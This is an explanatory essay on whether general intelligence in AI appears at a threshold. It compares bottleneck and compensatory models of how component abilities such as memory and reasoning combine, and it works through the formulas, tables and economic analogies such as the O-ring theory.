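# Does general intelligence appear at a threshold? Bottleneck and compensatory models of capability growth

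## Two questions: is the rise abrupt, and can strengths offset weaknesses?

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists, and more recently AI researchers, divide it into narrower abilities such as reasoning, memory, perception and learning. Most interesting tasks require several of these together, and researchers disagree about how overall competence changes as the separate abilities improve. Some expect it to stay low until the last necessary ability is good enough, and then to rise quickly. Others expect strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another, so that competence grows gradually. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of how abruptly competence rises with the question of whether strengths can offset weaknesses.

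In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it up to ten points for each of ten abilities from the leading psychological model of human cognition. (They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.) GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about novel problems, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. It got 0 because developers train such models before release, by adjusting their weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in their networks. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, nothing that a user tells a model in a chat changes its weights.

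Adding up the ten marks gives such a system a general capability score of 57 out of 100, the total that Hendrycks and colleagues report. But they also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that the total doesn't show. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next. Users partly make up for the missing memory by loading an entire codebase into the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once). This workaround uses a strong component to do the job of a weak one, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

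Newer systems have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In June 2026 the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun described an OpenAI feature that automatically collects and updates important information from a user's past conversations. The research organisation Epoch AI has had models play an obscure board game repeatedly while taking notes. In July, its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two.

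Results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hint at how much retention can improve performance. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the default software around it and 99.9 per cent with an alternative. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the alternative preserves the model's reasoning state between requests so it can reuse earlier work. It also condenses long conversations, so retained reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

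### Components, tasks and rules

A component capability is one of the separate abilities, such as working memory or planning, that a wider competence draws on. A composite task needs two or more component capabilities together. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, following a film needs hearing, vision and working memory. An aggregation rule is a function $F$ that turns the levels of the components, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each between 0 and 1, into a level of overall competence, $C = F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A viability threshold is the lowest level of a component at which the whole can work. For example, someone who cannot tell letters apart cannot read, however large their vocabulary.

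In a bottleneck model, components combine so that the weakest one limits the whole, and strength elsewhere helps little or not at all. In a compensatory model, strength in one component can offset weakness in another.

All of this assumes that the levels of the components determine overall competence, which may not be true. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network whose learning can be described with exact mathematics. It explains how a learner can know the premises of an inference and still fail to combine them, and how a single linking fact can then enable many new inferences at once. The formula still holds if the link is counted as another component, but then a sudden gain in competence may come from a component that nobody had thought to list.

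### Speed and trade-off

Abruptness concerns the path of $C$ over time, or over training, or over the size of a model. Compensation concerns the shape of $F$ at a single moment: if memory fell by a tenth, how much extra reasoning would bring competence back to where it was? The chain rule of calculus connects them (where $F$ is smooth enough to have derivatives):

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}$$

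The terms $\partial F/\partial x_i$ come from the aggregation rule, and the terms $dx_i/dt$ describe how the components change over time. Either can make $C$ rise fast, so we cannot infer the rule from a graph of competence over time alone. The rise can be fast or slow under either a bottleneck or a compensatory rule.

Most people picture an abrupt rise combined with a bottleneck. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a small image generator on pictures of shapes with three properties: circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations, and the researchers then asked for a small blue triangle, which the generator had never seen. It got the shape and size roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but colour lagged because most of the training pictures were red. Extra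 skill with shapes could not make up for the wrong colour, so small blue triangles appeared only around the 40th pass, quite suddenly, when the generator managed blue for this combination.

A capability can rise gradually even when there is a bottleneck. A convoy travels at the speed of its slowest ship, so if that ship gets slightly faster every year, so does the convoy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) derives steady growth even though it counts a model as having failed on a piece of text if it gets any of the test questions on that piece wrong. In this theory, a model that does reasonably well on single skills does about as well on pairs of skills after a tenfold increase in scale, and on groups of four after another tenfold increase.

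League tables and school marks are familiar examples of compensation with gradual growth. *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a country that scores 37.04 for sustainability and 59.60 for lifestyle in an international index of talent. Its score for retaining talent is the average, 48.32. A point gained on lifestyle cancels a point lost on sustainability, and if the indicators change gradually from year to year, so does the average.

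The remaining combination, compensation with an abrupt rise, is also possible. Suppose planners join towns at random, some by road and some by rail. While the average town has fewer than one link, the map consists of small isolated clusters. Once the average passes one, a single giant cluster forms. If there are very many towns, this cluster contains about 18 per cent of them at an average of 1.1 links per town, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2. Roads and railways are perfect substitutes because only the total number of links matters. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) relates the emergence of skills in language models to this transition. More generally, any rule that applies a steep function $g$ to a weighted sum, $C = g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)$, allows full compensation and can produce a sudden rise.

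The order in which abilities appear is somewhat more informative than the speed of their appearance about whether strengths can offset weaknesses. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked test tasks during the training of language models and found that composite skills reliably emerge after their constituents. A bottleneck would produce that order. Under strong compensation, we would expect at least some composite skills to appear while a constituent was still missing.

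### The rules as formulas

The simplest compensatory rule is the weighted sum,

$$C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

with positive weights that add up to 1. The weights look like statements of importance, but Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna insist that they are really rates of exchange: they fix how much of one component makes up for a loss in another.

The product, $C = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n$, suits a task made of steps that must all succeed. If $x_i$ is the chance of getting step $i$ right, and the steps are independent, the product is the chance of completing the task. The minimum, $C = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, depends only on the weakest component. A hard threshold on every component gives $C = 1$ if each $x_i$ reaches its viability threshold $c_i$, and $C = 0$ otherwise. A mixed rule may be more realistic, with $C = 0$ if any component is below its threshold and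 the components trading off as in a weighted sum once all are above.

One family contains several of these rules as special cases. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalized mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $p$ is the compensability exponent, the parameter that sets how far components offset one another. At $p = 1$ it is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For $p$ at or below 0, a single component at zero brings the whole to zero, which is awkward for a system like GPT-5, and Fourati puts a tiny floor under every component to keep the formula usable.

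Economists use the same formula for factories that combine labour and machinery, and they describe it by its elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-p)$. With two components, keeping competence constant after a small loss in $x_1$ requires a gain in $x_2$ that is $(x_2/x_1)^{1-p}$ times as large. If $x_1$ is 0.1 and $x_2$ is 0.9, this factor is 1 for the ordinary average, 9 for the geometric mean and 81 for the harmonic mean. The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio $x_2/x_1$ changes when the factor changes by one per cent. It is infinite for the average (perfect substitutes), 1 for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum, where no gain in the stronger component makes up for any loss in the weaker.

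Two hypothetical systems show how much depends on the choice of model. System A has levels (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), rather like a strong reasoner with very little memory, and system B has (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

| Rule | $p$ | Elasticity | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 1 | infinite | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Weighted sum, half the weight on the third component | – | infinite | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
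| Generalized mean | 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| Product | – | 1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | B |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Hard threshold at 0.5 | – | – | 0 | 1 | B |

A comes out ahead only under the equally weighted sum. Within the generalized mean the ranking flips at a $p$ of about 0.79, an elasticity of nearly 5, which is still a long way from anything one would call a bottleneck. The ranking also flips under a plain weighted sum once the third component carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. So someone who judges B the more capable system has not thereby committed themselves to a bottleneck model. (With a hard threshold at 0.05 both systems pass, and at 0.7 both fail.)

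Comparing how scores respond to improvements distinguishes the rules better than comparing rankings. Raising both of A's strong components to a perfect 1.0 increases the equally weighted sum from 0.63 to 0.70, but the harmonic mean only from 0.245 to 0.25, and leaves the minimum unchanged. Raising the weak component from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the sum but increases the harmonic mean to 0.42. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna make the same comparison for a country that scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One extra point on either water or sanitation raises the average by 5 per cent. It raises the geometric mean by about 4 per cent if added to water and about 20 per cent if added to sanitation.

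The degree of compensation a researcher finds depends on the scale of measurement. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a researcher who measures components on a logarithmic scale can find perfect compensation in the same data where a colleague finds only partial compensation. The minimum is less sensitive to scale, because the weakest component is still the weakest if we apply the same increasing function to all of them. Claims about intermediate values of $p$ mean little until someone has defined the scale for measuring each component, such as memory.

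### What "abrupt" can mean

In the strictest sense, an abrupt rise is a discontinuity, either a jump or a break in slope at an exact point. The hard threshold rule produces a jump. The giant cluster of towns produces a break in slope, because its share grows from zero without jumping. Even that break exists only with infinitely many towns. With a thousand, the curve bends over a short range. A discontinuity is therefore a feature of a mathematical model, and measurements on a finite system can at most be consistent with one.

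In a looser sense, an abrupt rise is smooth but steep, covering most of the range of ability in a short interval. Much talk of emergent abilities (abilities near chance in smaller or earlier models and well above chance in larger or later ones) is compatible with this sense. Whether the rise looks abrupt depends on the axis. The growth that Arora and Goyal derive is steady when plotted against the logarithm of scale, but against time it could look sudden or slow, depending on how fast developers enlarge their models.

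Competence can also rise faster than its components. When Okawa and colleagues averaged the generator's accuracy on shape, size and colour, progress looked smooth, but when they multiplied the three accuracies from the same training run, it looked sudden. The suddenness therefore came partly from the scoring. Multiplying is hardly arbitrary, however, since an image with even one wrong attribute, such as a small red triangle, is not what the researchers had asked for.

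They also offer a toy model of the effect. Suppose that a learner has a chance $q$ of acquiring each component at each step, independently, and never forgets. The chance of having all $n$ components after $t$ steps is then

$$P = \left(1 - (1-q)^t\right)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.1, a single component goes from a 10 per cent chance to a 90 per cent chance between steps 1 and 22. A composite of ten stays below 10 per cent until step 15 and reaches 90 per cent at about step 43. The composite's rise is therefore slower, taking 28 steps against 21. It looks abrupt because it follows a long flat stretch, and because the composite gains 80 percentage points over those 28 steps while each component gains only about 20.

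If competence is instead the minimum of its components, it changes exactly as fast as whichever component is weakest at the time. A strict bottleneck therefore produces a sudden rise only if the limiting component improves suddenly or crosses a viability threshold.

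## The bottleneck view: competence waits for the weakest component

People who expect general competence to arrive suddenly usually reason in something like these steps:

1. General competence needs several component capabilities, each at or above its viability threshold.
2. No component can stand in for another.
3. The components improve together.
4. So overall competence stays low for a long time, then rises quickly when the last component becomes adequate.

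The first two steps explain why competence comes late, but they are compatible with a gradual rise, as the convoy example showed. The argument for a fast rise depends on the claim about timing. Overall competence rises quickly if all the components become adequate within the same few years, or if most have been ready for years and the last one improves fast. Some arguments about human origins also have this form, but the best-known recent versions concern AI, and they mostly rely on the last component improving fast.

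### Reverse salients and last bottlenecks

In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick starts from jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities compared with the human pattern. A model can be excellent at difficult mathematics and poor at simple visual puzzles. Mollick holds that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electrical systems and noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Hughes named such problems after the stretch of a military front line that lags behind the rest. Engineers concentrate on the lagging part, and when they fix it the whole system can leap forward.

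Mollick's main example is slide decks. For over a year, language models had been able to condense a book into an outline and suggest analogies for it. To make the slides, though, they had to write code that built a PowerPoint file, and the results were rather dull. Then Google released an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, that could draw a whole slide as one picture with legible text. Google's NotebookLM combined it with a language model and could suddenly produce decks in almost any visual style. Mollick expects more of these "lurches" and names memory, real-time learning and physical action as candidates for the next one.

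The example is better evidence that competence can rise fast than that nothing can substitute for a missing component. Writing code made up for not being able to draw, and the slides it produced were usable and improving. Competence at making decks was therefore well above zero before the new image generator arrived.

Another of Mollick's cases shows that how much a bottleneck matters depends on the outcome we measure. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. This took two days, and they estimated the equivalent human effort at about twelve work-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them. The gaps therefore still prevent AI from doing the whole job alone, but they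 barely limit how much one expert can get done with it.

One Useful Thing also does not predict a single threshold. Mollick writes that every sudden advance so far has left further work for people, such as getting everyone involved in a project to agree. If different tasks need different missing components, and AI gains those components at different times, the total number of tasks it can do may grow fairly smoothly. General intelligence would appear at a single threshold only if most tasks needed the same last component.

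Long-term memory storage is the obvious candidate, as Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Adam Khoja co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Dan Hendrycks, its lead author, contributed substantially to the article. Khoja and Hiscott call the full system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link" and sort the remaining weaknesses by the size of the advance each would need. Most need only ordinary research and engineering. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. Memory storage is the exception because they think it needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, though probably nothing as large as the invention of the pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

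It is easy to misidentify a bottleneck. Top models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns that psychologists use to measure reasoning. When researchers described the same problems in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The weak component was apparently perception rather than reasoning.

Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95 out of 100 under *A Definition of AGI* by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. The total is a plain sum of scores on ten abilities, so in principle strength in one can fully compensate for weakness in another. But a total above 95 requires more than half marks on every ability, including memory storage, so at that level the sum behaves much like a bottleneck.

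The components have not all improved together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score rose from 27 to 57 while memory storage stayed at zero. An abrupt rise would therefore depend on how fast memory goes from useless to adequate. Khoja and Hiscott hope for a moment like the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. So far memory seems to be improving gradually, with automatically updated notes on past conversations and modest gains from practice at Epoch AI's board game. This is weak evidence against a sudden rise, because a system that keeps learning by changing its own weights might still appear suddenly.

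### Ten components at once

The long flat stretch in the argument comes from the product rule. If a task needs $n$ components and each works with the same probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of success is $r^n$. With ten components:

| Reliability of each component | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

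The chance of success, $r^n$, has slope $nr^{n-1}$. With ten components at 0.5, raising each by one percentage point adds about a fiftieth of a point to the chance of success. At 0.95, the same improvement adds more than six points. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this kind of multiplication partly explains emergent abilities in large models.

The formula also explains why early work on a single component can look wasted. With all ten components at 0.5, making one perfect raises the chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The same improvement made last, when the other nine are already perfect, raises it from 50 to 100 per cent.

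But $r^n$ depends on two assumptions that are often false. One is that the components fail independently. If they all tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance that all of them succeed can be as high as $r$ itself, which for ten components at 0.8 means 80 per cent rather than 11. The other is that nobody can catch and repair a mistake along the way. If a checker spots every failure and allows up to four tries at each step, a component that works half the time succeeds 94 per cent of the time, and all ten succeed 52 per cent of the time, up from 0.1 per cent without retries. So the formula suits a rocket launch better than writing software, where a programmer can run the tests and try again.

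### Waiting for the last arrival

In the toy model of the previous section, a learner who acquires each component with chance $q$ per step has all $n$ of them after $t$ steps with probability $(1-(1-q)^t)^n$. Solving for the time at which this probability reaches a level $u$ gives

$$t(u) = \frac{\ln\left(1-u^{1/n}\right)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

With $q$ at 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Components needed | Step at which the chance is 10% | Step at which it is 90% | Length of the rise |
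|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 45 | 43 |
| 10 | 31 | 89 | 58 |
| 100 | 74 | 134 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 179 | 60 |

Adding components delays the rise without shortening it. Each tenfold increase in their number postpones the end of the rise by about 45 steps, while its length settles at around 60 steps. The rise gets sharper only relative to the time that has already passed. With one component, the 90 per cent point comes 22 times as late as the 10 per cent point, with ten components about three times as late, and with a thousand one and a half times as late. On a logarithmic time axis, the rise would look more sudden as components are added, although there is no discontinuity.

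The joint result also understates the learner's progress. At step 31, the learner has about eight of the ten components on average, but only a 10 per cent chance of having all ten.

This formula is $r^n$ again, with $r$ following a curve that slows down as it approaches 1. The slowdown works against a sudden rise, because the chance that all ten components work goes from 10 to 90 per cent while each component goes from 79 to 99 per cent, the slowest stretch of the curve. Components that don't slow down give a different result. In the first four rows below, an improving component takes 80 months to get from 10 to 90 per cent.

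| How the ten components improve | Time for the whole to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| All together, in a straight line | 20 months |
| All together, along an S-shaped (logistic) curve | 58 months |
| All together, slowing towards perfection as in the toy model | 108 months |
| Nine already perfect, the tenth in a straight line | 80 months |
| Nine already perfect, the tenth in a straight line but 20 times as fast | 4 months |

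When components grow together, overall competence can rise in a quarter of the time each component takes, but only if the components keep up their pace to the end. A lagging component that grows quickly more reliably produces a rapid rise, because overall competence then rises exactly as fast as that component does.

Uneven growth can also make the rise larger. Under the mixed rule, competence is zero if any component is below its threshold and an average of the components otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, if all ten components reach it together, competence jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then grows gradually. If nine of them are already at 0.95 when the tenth reaches 0.5, competence jumps from 0 to about 0.9. The largest jumps therefore occur when the components did not improve together, and Mollick's slide decks are closer to that case.

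### Weak links in economics

Economists worked out the mathematics of weak links long before anyone applied it to language models. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. In his model a product needs $n$ tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill $q$ is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's contribution, on average. A $q$ of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 per cent of its value. Expected output is

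$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\,(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n)\,nB,$$

where $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to capital, and $B$ is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly.

This is the product rule, which is less strict than the minimum because a better cook still raises the value of a restaurant with poor waiters. But no $q$ can exceed 1, so one worker at 0.5 limits output to at most half of its potential, however good the others are. Kremer also rules out trading quantity for quality, so his firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

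Because skills multiply, a good worker adds more value beside other good workers, and Kremer shows that firms will therefore group people of similar skill. Skilled teams also attract more capital because they waste less of it. Once capital is included, output grows in proportion to $q^{n/(1-\alpha)}$. With ten tasks and an $\alpha$ of one third, the exponent is 15, and a team of workers all at 0.9 produces only about a fifth as much as a perfect team. Kremer offers this as one explanation for the huge differences in productivity between countries. He cites a study of early twentieth-century textile mills in which one New England worker did as much as nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China, on the same equipment. He concedes that each of the facts he cites may have other causes. His model's output curve rises steeply, but it has no jumps.

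Firms' decisions can cause sudden jumps in automation. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest, which changes how much the firm would gain by automating those too. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, even if the machines have been improving smoothly. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use a stricter bottleneck, in which the steps of production combine in fixed proportions (a Leontief structure, equivalent to the minimum rule). A firm may hand a step to AI even though a person does it better, because AI already handles the neighbouring steps. In this model, the returns to better AI can follow something like a J-curve, dipping before they rise. A sudden change in which tasks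 firms give to AI is therefore poor evidence that AI's abilities changed suddenly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to AI research itself. Simpler models treat research as a single quantity of effort. Tadepalli points out that on such a model some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the replacement model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share $a$ of them. There are $L$ human researchers, and enough computing power to do the work of $X$ more. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $s$, is below 1, so plenty of one task makes up only partly for a shortage of another. As long as computing power is plentiful enough, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, and research output is

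$$R = \left[a^{1/s}X^{(s-1)/s} + (1-a)^{1/s}L^{(s-1)/s}\right]^{s/(s-1)}.$$

The exponent $(s-1)/s$ is negative, so the term with $X$ shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. With unlimited computing power only the human term remains, and output reaches a ceiling of

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-a)^{1/(1-s)}}.$$

When $s = 0$, all $L$ researchers move to the tasks that are not automated. Each of those tasks gets $1/(1-a)$ times as much attention as before, and output rises by the same factor. A higher $s$ raises the ceiling on output further, because abundant automated work partly makes up for scarcity elsewhere.

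| Share automated | Ceiling at $s=0$ | Ceiling at $s=0.5$ | Ceiling at $s=0.61$ | Output at $s=0.5$ if $X = 100L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2L | 4L | 6L | 4L |
| 0.9 | 10L | 100L | 370L | 55L |
| 0.99 | 100L | 10,000L | 134,000L | 101L |

Tadepalli's baseline for $s$ is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At $s = 0.5$, automating the first 90 per cent of tasks multiplies the ceiling by a hundred, and automating the next 9 per cent multiplies it by a hundred again. The last column shows that a laboratory may be able to use little of this increase. Output cannot exceed $L + X$, so if computing power does the work of only a hundred researchers for each human one, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation less than doubles output.

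The ceiling rises steeply but without a jump. Tadepalli dates the rise using measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of the length of task that a model completes half the time. On the baseline estimates, each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. With an $s$ of 0.61, that multiplies the ceiling by about ten. If the doublings come at regular intervals, the ceiling grows exponentially and very fast, but no particular date stands out.

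The model does have a threshold in the growth rate. AI progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power. Neither can substitute for the other, so the slower one limits progress. In Tadepalli's simulations, the first condition held in 85 per cent of cases, the second in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. These figures reflect guesses about uncertain inputs, and Tadepalli warns against reading the last one as the probability of runaway progress.

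Some growth economists stress the delay more than the eventual rise. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Faster growth requires automating the vast majority of such weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that at the level of individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and the tasks that stay with people hold back total output. Others expect this same bottleneck to disappear suddenly. Whether it disappears suddenly or gradually depends on how close together the last few weak links are automated, which the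 aggregation rule does not determine.

### Who chooses the list?

All of these arguments take the list of necessary components as given. A critic can object that people write the list after the fact, so no result could count against it. When a system fails, they find something it lacks and call that necessary, then cross it off if another system succeeds without it.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, tries to avoid this by setting four criteria for including an item on the list. Any general intelligence must need the item, not just human intelligence. The item must not follow from another item on the list, it must operate at its own level of description (computational, evolutionary, legal or economic, for example), and at least two independent research traditions must support it. Bakshi starts with 30 candidates and keeps 23, largely by merging those that overlap. Bakshi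 examines six in full: connecting symbols to things in the world, causal reasoning, embodiment, passing on culture, participating in institutions, and handling other agents' incentives. Bakshi describes the other 17 as candidates that still need investigation.

The length of the list matters a good deal if the components multiply. If each component works with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them work is 53 per cent for a list of six and 9 per cent for a list of 23. The same system can look halfway to general competence or far from it, depending on how many candidate components are kept on the list.

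Bakshi also makes five predictions and states what would refute each, which is more than most lists of requirements offer. One is that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. This prediction fails if scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within the same year. However, such a test can only show that two abilities are separate, and a system might still manage perfectly well without one of them. The claim that each item is necessary rests on Bakshi's judgement about human intelligence, the only general intelligence available for study. Bakshi admits this, and thinks the case is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for causal reasoning and connecting symbols to the world.

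One of Bakshi's examples seems to illustrate the critic's complaint that the requirement changes once a system has met it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5 per cent on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The organisers then released a harder version, on which reasoning models scored between single digits and 20 per cent. Bakshi concludes that the underlying gap had never closed, but GPT-6 Astra's results on the third version suggest that the setback was temporary.

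The objection applies less to Khoja and Hiscott. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on people's test results, not on the failures of AI systems. But the theory describes how human abilities differ and cluster, and an ability can be prominent in people without being necessary for every mind. One Useful Thing at least names some bottlenecks in advance, so Mollick will be shown wrong about memory if AI takes over wide areas of work while still lacking lasting memory.

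Bakshi's defence of the list is also in tension with the claim that the components improve together. Bakshi argues that progress on one requirement does not carry over to the others, and notes that better language models have not brought better control of robot bodies. If that is right, the requirements will probably be met at widely separated times, and a sudden rise would require the last one to be met quickly. That seems unlikely for requirements such as passing on culture and participating in institutions, which depend on long experience among other agents. Such experience seems harder to supply in a single release than a better image generator.

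## The compensatory view: strengths stand in for weaknesses

Defenders of the compensatory view reject the second step of the bottleneck argument, that no component can stand in for another. They agree that a composite task involves certain jobs, such as keeping track of a long list, but they doubt that each job depends on a single ability. A shopper with a poor memory can write the list down, and someone who cannot work out 7 × 8 may have memorized the answer. If most jobs can be done in several ways, a weak component makes performance somewhat slower or less reliable, and competence grows whenever any of those ways improves.

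### Ways round a weak component

A strong ability can sometimes make up for a weak one in the same mind. Knowledge can replace reasoning, as when a doctor recognises a rash instead of deducing its cause. Reynolds suggests that people rely more on long-term knowledge when stress weakens their working memory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case for language models in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Models know far more than any person and can learn from the text in their context windows, although Amodei calls this a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. He isn't sure, but he thinks these two strengths "may just be enough" for extremely capable AI, even if no model ever learns continually as people do.

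A system with weak intuition can compensate by searching through more options. A strong chess player often sees a good move at once, while a weaker player may find the same move by trying out many. Language models can likewise attempt a problem repeatedly, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes outperform much larger ones when given enough computing power while answering. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats this as a budgeting problem, in which a smaller model gets more attempts for the same money. Suppose a large model solves a problem on 40 per cent of attempts, and a model that costs a tenth as much to run solves it on 10 per cent. If attempts fail independently, ten attempts by the small model will produce at least one correct answer 65 per cent of the time, though a person or program must still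 identify it.

A tool or an external store can also compensate for a weakness. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, a log of every observation, action and result. The surrounding software kept the log, and the agents searched it with short programs they wrote themselves. The log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, and multiplied them by up to 2.2 on NetHack, a dungeon game that the agents played several times in a row. Agents without the log could already write notes to themselves, so the gain came from having the complete record. The gain grew as the agents got more powerful ways of searching, while extra note-taking tools added little, so programming skill was substituting for much of what memory would otherwise do.

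A system that notices its errors can also compensate for a weakness by retrying. In one game that Fox and colleagues describe, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules as it understood them. It then replayed its past moves through the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones, and revised a rule.

Finally, people can reorganise a task so that it hardly needs the weak component. The researchers who described Raven's matrices in words did this for perception. Programmers did it for memory long before language models existed, because a codebase contains most of what a newcomer has to learn about a project. Patel suspects this is why AI has advanced so fast in programming, and he doubts that many other jobs have an equivalent. If he is right, substitution is easiest where people have already written down what a worker needs to know.

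### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that any one of $m$ routes is enough to do a job, and that route $j$ works with probability $r_j$, independently of the others. The job fails only if every route fails, so the chance of success is

$$P = 1 - (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_m).$$

With three routes that each work half the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5 per cent. The product rule of the bottleneck view still applies to a task made of several jobs, but each job is now more likely to succeed than any single route. The results below are for ten jobs in a row, with every route working half the time.

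| Routes for each job | Chance that one job succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 94% | 52% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% |

Redundancy also softens the effect of a sudden advance. If a job has only one route, and that route suddenly goes from never working to always working, success goes from 0 to 100 per cent. If two other routes each already work half the time, the same advance raises success from 75 to 100 per cent. With many partial routes, even a series of sudden advances produces a fairly smooth curve. Suppose a new route appears every year and each works one time in five. Success then rises from 20 per cent in the first year to 36, 49, 59 and 67 per cent in the next four, and reaches 89 per cent in the tenth, with no single year adding more than 20 points.

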